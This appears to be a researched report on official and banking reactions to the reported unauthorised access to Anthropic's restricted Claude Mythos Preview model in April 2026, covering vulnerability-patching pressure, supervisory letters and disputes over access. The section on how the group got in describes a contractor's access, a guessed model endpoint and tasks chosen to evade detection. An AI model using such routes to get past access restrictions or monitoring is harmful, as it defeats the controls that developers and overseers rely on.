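# How regulators, lawmakers and banks reacted to the April 2026 breach of Claude Mythos Preview

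## The restricted model, the breach and the alarm that came before it

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code, trained by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in software. On 21 April, at 21:41 UTC, Bloomberg News reported that a small online group had been using the model without Anthropic's permission. Finance officials, central bankers and commercial banks had by then spent two weeks worrying about the model itself. Their reactions to the breach are therefore hard to isolate, since an official who spoke about "Mythos" in late April may have meant the breach or only the model. Anthropic has since released several successors, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

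### Why Anthropic kept the model from the public

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. A zero-day vulnerability is one unknown to anyone who could fix it, so no patch (a corrected piece of the software) exists. An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate jobs. Both used to take rare expertise, which is partly why many vulnerabilities went unnoticed for years in widely used programs.

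Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, gives the company's reasons for thinking that this had changed. In the preceding weeks, its staff had used Mythos Preview to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video; automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together so that someone with an ordinary user's rights could take complete control of the machine.

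A 15 April memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), highlights two more details from Anthropic's technical write-up. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for remotely exploitable flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic also did not deliberately train these skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, other developers who make their models better at programming should expect similar skills to appear, and Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

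Anthropic made these findings about its own product, and on 7 April outsiders could check only some of them. The company published details of some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it posted a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details that does not reveal them but lets anyone confirm later that the company had them at the time. Some outside testing followed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked Mythos Preview first among the models it tested on a simulated network.

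The argument for holding the model back is mostly about what security specialists call the patch window, the time between a flaw becoming usable by attackers and the fix being installed. A model can shorten the search for flaws to a night, but it does much less to speed up the rest of the process, in which a maintainer has to write the fix and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Sullivan & Cromwell told companies that installing a patch takes an up-to-date inventory of devices and applications, enough trained staff to test the patch before it goes live, and records of where it is still missing. By the firm's reading of Anthropic's figures, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the thousands of flaws when it wrote its memo. A public release on 7 April would have given attackers the same search tool while nearly all of those flaws were still unpatched.

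Anthropic instead chose a restricted release, offering the model only to users it had picked. The programme, Project Glasswing, was limited to defensive work, such as searching the participants' own code for flaws and running mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic named eleven partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a post of 2 June, puts the starting group at roughly 50, slightly more than the "about 40 companies" often given in news reports.

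The company committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and it promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it aimed to eventually release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

Participants in Project Glasswing used the model by sending requests over the internet, through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on those companies' servers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, while access through an account lasts only as long as the account works.

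### How the group got in

The breach began in a vendor environment, a computer system that connects an outside firm to a company's products. Some of Anthropic's contractors, including firms that evaluate its models, use the models through such a system.

Bloomberg's account, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length, describes a private Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and so had permission to use some of them. The group then correctly guessed where online Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview, based on the format the company had used for other models. A recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had revealed details of that format. Members first used Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day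 it was announced, and kept using it regularly for tasks like building simple websites.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relies on one unnamed person and on documentation that its reporters viewed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that the person backed the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could reach the model when the reporters watched, but much weaker evidence of what its members had typed over the previous two weeks.

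The description of the group as curious and harmless depends on Bloomberg's source. In the passages that Slashdot reproduces, this source is also the person with the contractor's access, and had asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The source therefore has every reason to describe the group that way, though the description may still be accurate. But the source also said the group stuck to simple websites to avoid detection by Anthropic, so the choice of tasks is weaker evidence of the members' intentions than it first seems. The source's claim that the group could use a number of other unreleased Anthropic models also rests on this anonymous account alone.

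Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. Its spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its third-party vendor environments. In SiliconANGLE's paraphrase, the company added that there was no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic did not confirm when the reported access began or how many people were involved. Because the company had only just begun investigating, "no indication" meant only that it had found no evidence of wider access so far.

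Other details were still missing in the first days. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) relayed that it was unclear which vendor was involved. According to VKTR, a trade publication, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group obtained access, whether it had cut off that access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group could still use the model. Six weeks later, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, on condition that each met its security requirements.

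### Two weeks of alarm before Bloomberg's report

In an earlier lapse, Anthropic left details about Mythos Preview in a database that anyone could open, and on 26 March Fortune magazine revealed that the model existed. Officials' alarm became public when the model was announced.

On 7 April, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of some of the largest American banks to an urgent, closed-door meeting. They wanted to make sure that the banks knew what Mythos Preview and similar models could do and were defending their systems against them. The Financial Times, writing on 17 April, dated the meeting only to the previous week and reported that Bessent had convened both the bankers and Powell. The 7 April date is the most precise available, and it is consistent with the Financial Times's dating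 and with the earliest news reports the law firm cites, which are from 8 April. The law firm also inferred that the meeting grew out of talks Anthropic was already holding with the US government. This seems likely, since it would be hard to assemble that many bank chiefs within hours of a press release.

On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke at Columbia University in New York. He said that events in the Gulf had looked like the latest challenge until news arrived about Anthropic. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". He said central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly. He thought the news had come "last Friday", which would be 10 April, but Anthropic made its announcement on Tuesday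 7 April. Bailey was describing a possibility that he wanted regulators to examine, a week before anyone outside the group and its contacts publicly mentioned a breach.

That same week, finance ministers, central bankers and regulators gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Mythos Preview dominated the discussions, though most attendees had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, strains in private credit and government debt, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. Dan Katz, the deputy head of the IMF and formerly Bessent's chief of staff, expected the subject to be an essential part of the international agenda for months. Officials were struck most by the model's ability to chain vulnerabilities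 together on its own, at a scale no human team could match. They thought this shifted the balance between attackers and defenders.

Officials were less sure what to do. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said that the technology could be "really bad" if it fell into the wrong hands, and that no governance framework existed to deal with it. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a body of global regulators, said that rules introduced too early may miss their target and distort how the technology develops, but that if regulators wait too long, things may already be out of control. Some regulators doubted that governments could agree on a joint response, given the geopolitical tensions of that spring. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said that his agency was only starting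 to work out an answer, though it had been hiring cyber specialists and had gained powers over the banks' main technology suppliers.

The bankers in Washington did not all share the officials' tone. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said that the model showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, which was also testing it, called AI "our friend" and expected it to continuously improve the bank's infrastructure. An executive at a large European bank that had not yet been able to try the model told the Financial Times that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Most of the people in Washington were in a similar position, reacting to Anthropic's account of a model that few of them could test. Access was uneven inside the US government as well. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks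 and critical infrastructure, had no access, as the title of Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) points out.

All of these statements concern the model and came before anyone had reported the breach, so they cannot be responses to it. If Bloomberg's source is right about the dates, though, the Discord group first used Mythos Preview on the day Bessent and Powell met the bankers, and had been using it for more than a week when Lagarde spoke about the model falling into the wrong hands.

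### Use, theft and attack

Much of the argument after 21 April failed to distinguish between three events that call for different remedies. Bloomberg reported unauthorised use, in which people send requests to a model that stays where its developer put it. The developer can in principle see those requests in its logs, and can stop them by closing the account or moving the model.

Stealing the weights would be far worse. The thief could run the model on other machines, remove its safeguards and share copies, and Anthropic could not monitor or stop any of it. Bloomberg's source did not describe anyone copying the weights, so the word "leaked" in some headlines overstates what has been reported.

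Someone willing to exploit an open vulnerability can attack a target without a theft or a breach. The attacker might be an authorised user who breaks the rules, or might use another company's model or none at all. Bloomberg's source said the group had attacked nobody and had run no prompts related to cybersecurity. Still, unauthorised use can lead to an attack without anyone gaining access to the weights, because an exploit is computer code, and a user who has obtained one from the model keeps it after the developer closes the account.

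## Finance ministries and bank supervisors pressed banks to strengthen their defences

Banks are an obvious target for attackers because they hold other people's money and often run old software. In the days after Bloomberg's report of 21 April, finance ministries and bank supervisors (the authorities that check whether banks are sound) in several countries told banks to prepare for faster and more frequent attacks. Most of these authorities had begun this work before the report, and nearly all spoke about the model without mentioning the breach. The exception was India, where an official linked the government's work to the breach.

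### Why a flaw at one bank worries the others

On 24 April, Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for both finance and financial services, explained why she thought banks needed special attention. According to the Financial Services Agency's official translation, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she accepted that cyberattacks on manufacturers and logistics companies do serious harm, but said they had not made people doubt the financial system. Banks are closely connected and move money in real time, so she thought an attack on them could quickly spread to markets and damage public confidence. Almost everyone in Japan has a financial account, and the accounts are also linked to public systems.

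Banks depend on confidence because they lend out much of their deposits and cannot repay all their depositors at once. If one bank loses access to its records, some customers of other banks may withdraw their money because they cannot easily find out whether their own bank runs the same software. Those withdrawals could leave a bank short of cash even if nobody had attacked it.

Shared software can spread the damage more directly, because banks use many of the same programs and suppliers. An exploit that works against one bank may work against every other bank that has not installed the fix. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, named Mythos Preview in its April 2026 bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and warned of "near-simultaneous exploitation" of institutions that scan for flaws only periodically and patch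 on a fixed schedule. In an ordinary crisis, healthy banks can lend to a troubled one or take over some of its business, but they are less able to help if the same attack has hit them too.

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, said in an interview of 13 May that Mythos Preview could turn a patch into an exploit, and carry out in hours attacks that used to take weeks (ECB, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint*, 2026). If so, a bank that installs a fix late may be in more danger than it was before the fix came out, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Banks usually fix minor flaws in longer cycles, but Elderson wanted them to treat these as urgent too, since the model can chain them together.

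Following his advice carries a risk, because any change to a working system can break it. OSFI cautioned that frequent patching increases the risk of outages. Some old systems receive no patches because their makers no longer support them, so a bank has to replace them or protect them in other ways.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that banks patch too slowly. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In a letter of 30 April, APRA (2026) reported that the firms' patching timetables did not consistently keep pace with the threat. The claim about public confidence was still a forecast. Katayama assumed that a far more capable attacker would cause prolonged disruption, but she said nobody yet knew exactly where or how.

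In South Korea last autumn, 37 financial companies, including four banks, reported 40 hacking incidents between 30 September and 3 November, according to the Financial Services Commission (2026), the country's top financial regulator. The attackers obtained about 473,000 items of personal information, mostly about employees and customers, and stole roughly 1 billion won, mainly from the management accounts of smaller firms. The regulator knew of no stolen account passwords. In mid-October investigators were still checking whether the attacks were connected and whether the hackers had used AI. The episode shows that hackers can attack many institutions within weeks, but the reported losses were small, and it is not evidence of the wider loss of confidence that Katayama feared.

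### India linked its response to the breach

Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, met the heads of the country's banks on 23 April, less than two days after Bloomberg's report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, chaired the meeting with her. Informist's *Sitharaman asks banks to get best cybersecurity experts to tackle AI risk* (2026) lists the other attendees: M. Nagaraju, the senior civil servant for financial services; Sanjay Bahl, the head of the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which handles cyber incidents; and senior officials from the Reserve Bank of India and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs systems that move money between banks.

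India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat from the latest AI model unprecedented. According to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), an account from India's public broadcaster, she directed banks to hire the best available security professionals and specialist agencies to strengthen their defences and monitoring. She also urged them to secure their IT systems, customer data and funds before any attack.

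Sitharaman also advised the Indian Banks' Association, the industry body, to develop a coordinated mechanism for responding quickly to threats. She wanted banks, CERT-In and other agencies to share threat intelligence in real time, and she told banks to report suspicious activity to the authorities immediately. If banks run the same software, an early report from one could let the others fix the same flaw before an attacker reached them. Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences* reported that Challa Srinivasulu Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, would lead the association's work.

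News On AIR reported that Sitharaman "directed" banks to hire experts but only "advised" them to report incidents and share intelligence. Its report includes no deadline, penalty or new regulation, so the meeting apparently created no new legal duty, although as a minister she has considerable influence over the banks.

The meeting was linked to the breach, but the evidence for the link is thin. Rediff's *Banks On Alert Over AI Security Risks* (2026) paraphrased an unnamed senior finance ministry official as saying that the ministry and the Reserve Bank were studying the risks to Indian finance "from this breach". Informist also connected the meeting with the unauthorised access, which it said could let someone exploit the model's power. Both outlets wrote that Anthropic had said the access took place, but in its initial statement Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of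 unauthorised access.

The official account mentions neither the breach nor Mythos Preview by name. Surabhi (2026), in *Mythos impact*, described a broader inquiry in which the ministry and the Reserve Bank had been assessing the model's effects on Indian finance, and the Reserve Bank had been holding its own consultations. The breach may have made the meeting more urgent, but India might well have held it anyway, as other countries did. Sitharaman's instructions would have made as much sense without the breach, since they concerned the banks' own defences and not the security of Anthropic's contractors, over which Indian banks had no control.

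Officials also offered reassurance. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reported that the authorities considered the risks unprecedented but the systems secure. Sitharaman said that Indian banks had always been "adequately equipped to meet any challenges and risks", which she attributed to their greater digitisation. If the threat was unprecedented, however, the banks' success against earlier attacks is weak evidence that they could withstand this one. Digitisation also gives attackers more systems to target.

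### Most other authorities were already at work

The Bank of England had planned its talks with the industry before Bloomberg's report. On 13 April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group would discuss the model within two weeks. The group, which the Bank co-chairs with the industry's trade body, UK Finance, brings together British financial authorities, financial firms and the National Cyber Security Centre.

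After the group met on 22 April, its co-chairs said that the financial industry was "prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly", according to James (2026), writing for Reuters. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) appeared at 18:34 UTC that day, about 21 hours after the first report of the breach, but the passages James quotes are about AI models in general. In his account, the co-chairs cited no test results to show that the industry was prepared. They encouraged firms to use AI in their defences, look into automating their responses and read guidance from an industry body that shares threat information. One of the co-chairs represents these firms, so I would treat the statement as a self-assessment.

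 The British authorities were less reassuring three weeks later, when they warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become progressively more exposed.

Reuters' *Japan’s financial watchdog to meet top banks to discuss Mythos AI model* (2026) reported on 22 April, Tokyo time, that Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, would meet the country's three largest banks on Friday 24 April. Bloomberg's report was then only hours old, so the agency had probably planned the meeting already. The governor of the Bank of Japan, the head of the Tokyo Stock Exchange and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office also attended.

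The meeting ended with an agreement to set up a working group, which Katayama described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. Reuters' *Japan launches financial task force amid AI security fears* (2026) quotes her as calling the situation "a crisis that is already at hand", which the official translation renders as "a threat that is already upon us". The banks had told her that each could find out only so much alone. She also wanted the IT companies that distribute patches to take part, but she set no target date and announced no new rule. When a reporter asked whether the group would look at restricting AI, she said she doubted that restrictions were possible, since future systems might be freely available to everyone. She did not mention the breach in her answers.

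The Paypers' *Hong Kong SFC warns firms on AI-driven cyber threats* dates the resulting Japanese forum to mid-May. By 16 June, the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use Mythos, according to a reporter quoted in another Financial Services Agency transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). The reporter was asking about news from the previous weekend that the model would be suspended.

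In a more modest statement on 23 April, a spokesperson for Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the government was working with software providers, including Anthropic, to make sure it knew about emerging vulnerabilities. Murdoch and Pal (2026) also reported in *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* that the central banks of Australia and New Zealand had said the day before that they were monitoring the model's release. Australia's banking association said its members were talking to regulators. In that report, none of them mentioned the breach or announced any requirements for banks.

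The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's larger banks, began this work in mid-April. *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, cited one unnamed source who said that supervisors were gathering information about the model and would ask banks how prepared they were. They planned to ask during their regular conversations with bank staff and had not scheduled a special meeting with top management.

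Several other authorities had also acted before Bloomberg's report:

- In South Korea, the Financial Services Commission held an emergency review on 15 April with other supervisory bodies and chief information security officers, as The Korea Times (2026) reported.
- The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sent an advisory to every financial institution on 17 April. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026) attributes it to the launch of Mythos and to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had adapted for defensive security work.
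- The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) said on 20 April that it had contacted major banks and would soon bring forward a new framework, according to Murdoch and Ngui (2026), in *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*.

On 27 April, after the breach became public, Singapore's banking association said it was helping members share intelligence and coordinate their defences, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026). The association described the threat as coming from advanced models generally.

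Canadian officials had met bank executives on 10 April. On 29 April, eight days after Bloomberg's report, OSFI emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers. Reuters later obtained the email through an access-to-information request. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* reports that OSFI named the model as one that leaves institutions much less time to reduce their risks, and pointed them to a bulletin of sound practices. In the parts quoted, OSFI wrote about the model's abilities and did not mention the breach.

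### What banks actually had to do

Meetings and warnings do not necessarily oblige a bank to change what it does. Asked about the ECB's guides for banks in his May interview, Elderson said that binding obligations come from European regulations and from national laws that put European directives into effect. He said a supervisor's guide sets out expectations as a starting point for discussion, and a bank can comply with the law without adopting every good practice in the guide.

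By that standard, the authorities mostly issued advice in April. OSFI wrote that institutions "can consider" measures such as testing patches faster and tightening limits on who can reach which systems, though it tied these measures to guidelines it already expected institutions to follow. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published a joint statement on 15 May. They told firms to take active steps in areas from board oversight to recovery after an attack, but added in a footnote that the note was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Two weeks later, Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*, reported that the Bank and the FCA were not looking to regulate AI in the sector, given how fast the technology was moving.

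APRA used stronger language in its letter of 30 April, promising tougher supervision and, "where appropriate", enforcement if firms failed to manage AI risks adequately. Most of the letter was about firms' own use of AI, and one paragraph discussed the threat from models such as Mythos. Cyber Impact, a commentary site, quotes APRA's Therese McCarthy Hockey as saying that the agency was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". Firms' duties therefore stayed the same, but the letter made it harder for them to argue that they did not know what APRA expected.

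Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, sent its own letter on 8 May, telling firms not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their security, according to the law firm Ashurst. In June, Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026) reported that APRA had asked big lenders to share tools and insights with smaller ones. Cyber Daily used both "instructed" and "asked", so it is unclear how firm the request was. ASIC and APRA's *Resilience at frontier AI speed* summarises a later roundtable, where participants spoke of a growing urgency to match awareness with evidence of implementation and practical testing. This implies that implementation and testing had lagged behind awareness.

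Elderson of the ECB said in May that euro area banks had no access to Mythos Preview but that this was "not an excuse for inaction", because similar abilities might soon be widely available. Banks could use the AI tools they already had to search for their own flaws. Euro area finance ministers meanwhile demanded access to the model, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*.

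On 7 July, eleven weeks after Bloomberg's report, the head of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, called on each of them to submit an action plan by 31 October with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. In the short term, she wanted banks to:

- patch faster and in larger volumes, beginning with systems that attackers can reach from the internet;
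- improve their monitoring and their ability to detect attacks;
- check that they were managing the risks from suppliers properly.

She also told banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 stress test of how well they could withstand a cyberattack.

Buch based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that already bound the banks. She said the plan "should be submitted", but in practice a bank would struggle to ignore a request with a deadline from its own supervisor. The law firm Linklaters, in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), likewise described the ECB as using DORA to turn attention to cyber resilience. Buch did not mention the breach and described the threat as a long-term shift not tied to any single tool.

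In a circular of 2 June, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) said it expected banks to review their defences, recovery plans and backups. It also set up a task force and planned a first trial, in late 2026, of a framework for testing how banks respond once an attacker has got in. A code of practice for banks that the authorities class as critical infrastructure took effect on the same day. The code was probably not a response to Mythos Preview, because its duties come from an ordinance on critical computer systems and the HKMA had consulted the industry extensively before issuing it.

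Singapore kept to coordination and pressure on boards. *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reported in early May that MAS had met the chief executives of major financial institutions and that the country's cyber agency had urged owners of critical systems to commission board-level reviews. A joint taskforce of MAS and the banks had been bringing members together since May, but MAS and ABS (2026) did not announce it until 28 July.

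In May, South Korea's financial regulator decided to ease its network separation rules so that firms could use AI to defend themselves, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). The rules require financial firms to keep internal systems apart from outside networks, which makes it harder for hackers to get in but also harder for firms to use AI services that run elsewhere. Easing them will make firms safer only if AI tools protect them more than the isolation did.

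In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, written on 23 July, Andrew Bailey (2026) rejected as "totally wrong" a Daily Mail writer's claim that the Bank of England's own defences were unsophisticated. He said the public should worry more about the wider risk to the financial sector. He pointed to the Bank's requirement that banks prove they can detect attacks, patch quickly and recover, using stress tests and penetration tests, in which specialists attack a firm's systems with its permission. This obligation is real and produces better evidence than a group's statement that the sector is prepared, but Bailey presented it as something the Bank already did, after years of similar warnings. His newer request was for countries to coordinate the testing of advanced models before their wider release, which a bank supervisor cannot bring about alone.

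### Supervisors also cut back some of their checks

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal republished on 20 May. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while regulators and banks tested the new technology. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. It declined to comment on the pause, and the Fed had no immediate comment.

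The same sources insisted that the delay did not mean less oversight, since examiners were still talking to the banks about security. There is some evidence that the banks were using the time to strengthen their defences. Jamie Dimon said that JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" working on the problem full time, and Noonan and colleagues reported that after several weeks of testing, some of the early panic inside the big banks had given way to a long to-do list. It is hard to say how much of this work the regulators prompted, because these banks had access to the model and could see for themselves what it found.

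European banks wanted similar relief. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group, asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and penetration tests and to cancel an annual questionnaire on IT risk. AFME's *Frontier AI* argued that these exercises occupy the same specialists who have to make the repairs. The ECB partly agreed. In her July letter, Buch moved the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and said that the ECB would consider changes to inspections case by case.

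The banks' argument is strongest for the questionnaire, which takes up specialists' time without fixing anything. It is weaker for penetration tests, which can show whether the repairs worked. Bailey cited this kind of test as proof of resilience. The ECB at least asked for a written plan when it postponed the questionnaire. Noonan and colleagues do not report that American regulators asked for anything comparable in return for the pause.

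Examinations can also create a security risk, since a file describing a bank's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. US banking agencies later acknowledged this risk and agreed on a common approach to handling highly sensitive information during examinations. Their statement imposed no new supervisory expectations on banks, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026).

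## Central bankers and banks disputed who should have access

Supervisors were urging banks to find the flaws in their own systems, but most banks did not have access to Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic had given the model to roughly 50 organisations, most of them American. European officials wanted Anthropic to give more organisations access, while the White House wanted to keep the group small, at least outside government.

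### The case for wider access

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, the country's central bank, called for wider access in a speech in Rome on 21 April. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) is timestamped 06:40 UTC, about 15 hours before Bloomberg reported the breach, so as far as Nagel's audience knew, Anthropic's restriction was working.

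The speech was mostly about AI's abilities, its economic effects and Europe's position in the global AI race, with only a few sentences on Mythos. Nagel (2026) called the model a "double-edged sword" because it could help either defenders or attackers. He said that "we must prevent the misuse of this technology" and that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions". Koranyi's Reuters report, *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*, combined the two statements and presented wide access as a way to prevent misuse. In the speech, Nagel justified wide access only by fair competition. The two aims can conflict, because any new user might misuse the model. They can also support each other, because a bank that finds and fixes its own flaws leaves fewer for attackers, but Nagel did not make that argument. He also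 did not say which institutions were "relevant" or who should choose them.

Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, gave a more practical reason for wider access on 29 April, eight days after Bloomberg's report of the breach. He told Reuters that the banks he had met understood the threat but could not test which of their vulnerabilities the model would find. He wanted the European Commission and European governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", to share the technology. He also worried that companies without it could come to depend on help from the state. The Reuters article does not mention the breach, so it is unclear whether Theurer had considered it.

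Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, objected to Anthropic choosing who got access. On 17 April, four days before Bloomberg's report, he complained that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. He wanted a public agency to oversee such decisions, so giving more banks access could have satisfied Nagel but not him.

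### Which banks had the model

Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026) described which banks had access to Mythos on 20 April, the day before the breach became public. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as a user. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had told investors that their banks also had access. Reuters relied on one unnamed source each for its reports that Bank of America and Citigroup had access. Several senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access.

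Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage, and one source expected them to raise this with the US Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment. If, as a source said, Bank of America had also been in Project Glasswing from the start, JPMorgan had only a small lead over its largest American rival. The bigger gap was between the large American banks and everyone else. Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported on 13 May that large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses.

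Access to the model gave banks a limited advantage, because they buy much of their software. When Microsoft or Cisco used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own products, every customer could install the patch, even those without the model. Access matters more for programs that a bank wrote itself, sometimes decades ago, since no supplier will check those.

Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that "everyone is trying to gain access", but that he thought it was right to limit access for now. He also said the model was not causing panic at his bank.

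British banks seemed closer to getting access. According to Nolan, the Bank of England had pressed Anthropic on their behalf and announced that British banks would start getting access in the week of 20 April. Becker wrote on 29 April that Anthropic also planned to give European banks access soon, according to sources who had recently spoken to Reuters. Euro area banks were still waiting for access two weeks later.

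### Public bodies also had to wait

Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) appeared on the same day as Bloomberg's report and concerned only the model. CISA could not use Mythos Preview, although other parts of the US government could. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it.

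It is not clear that Anthropic had refused CISA access. The company had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and both declined to tell Axios why CISA lacked access. CISA was also poorly placed to seek it, because it had lost more than a third of its staff and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. CISA's lack of access was likely to affect other organisations, because security teams at banks and power companies often look to the agency to learn which threats to deal with first.

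CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in June, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). One of them, a US official, said the White House's national cyber director still had not set clear parameters for using it.

The Federal Reserve waited longer for access. It helped summon the bank chiefs in April to warn them about Mythos Preview, but did not have the model for at least three months afterwards, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. On 15 July, twelve weeks after the breach became public, the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other advanced models for the Fed and other institutions, and said, "We are not the deciders as to who has access."

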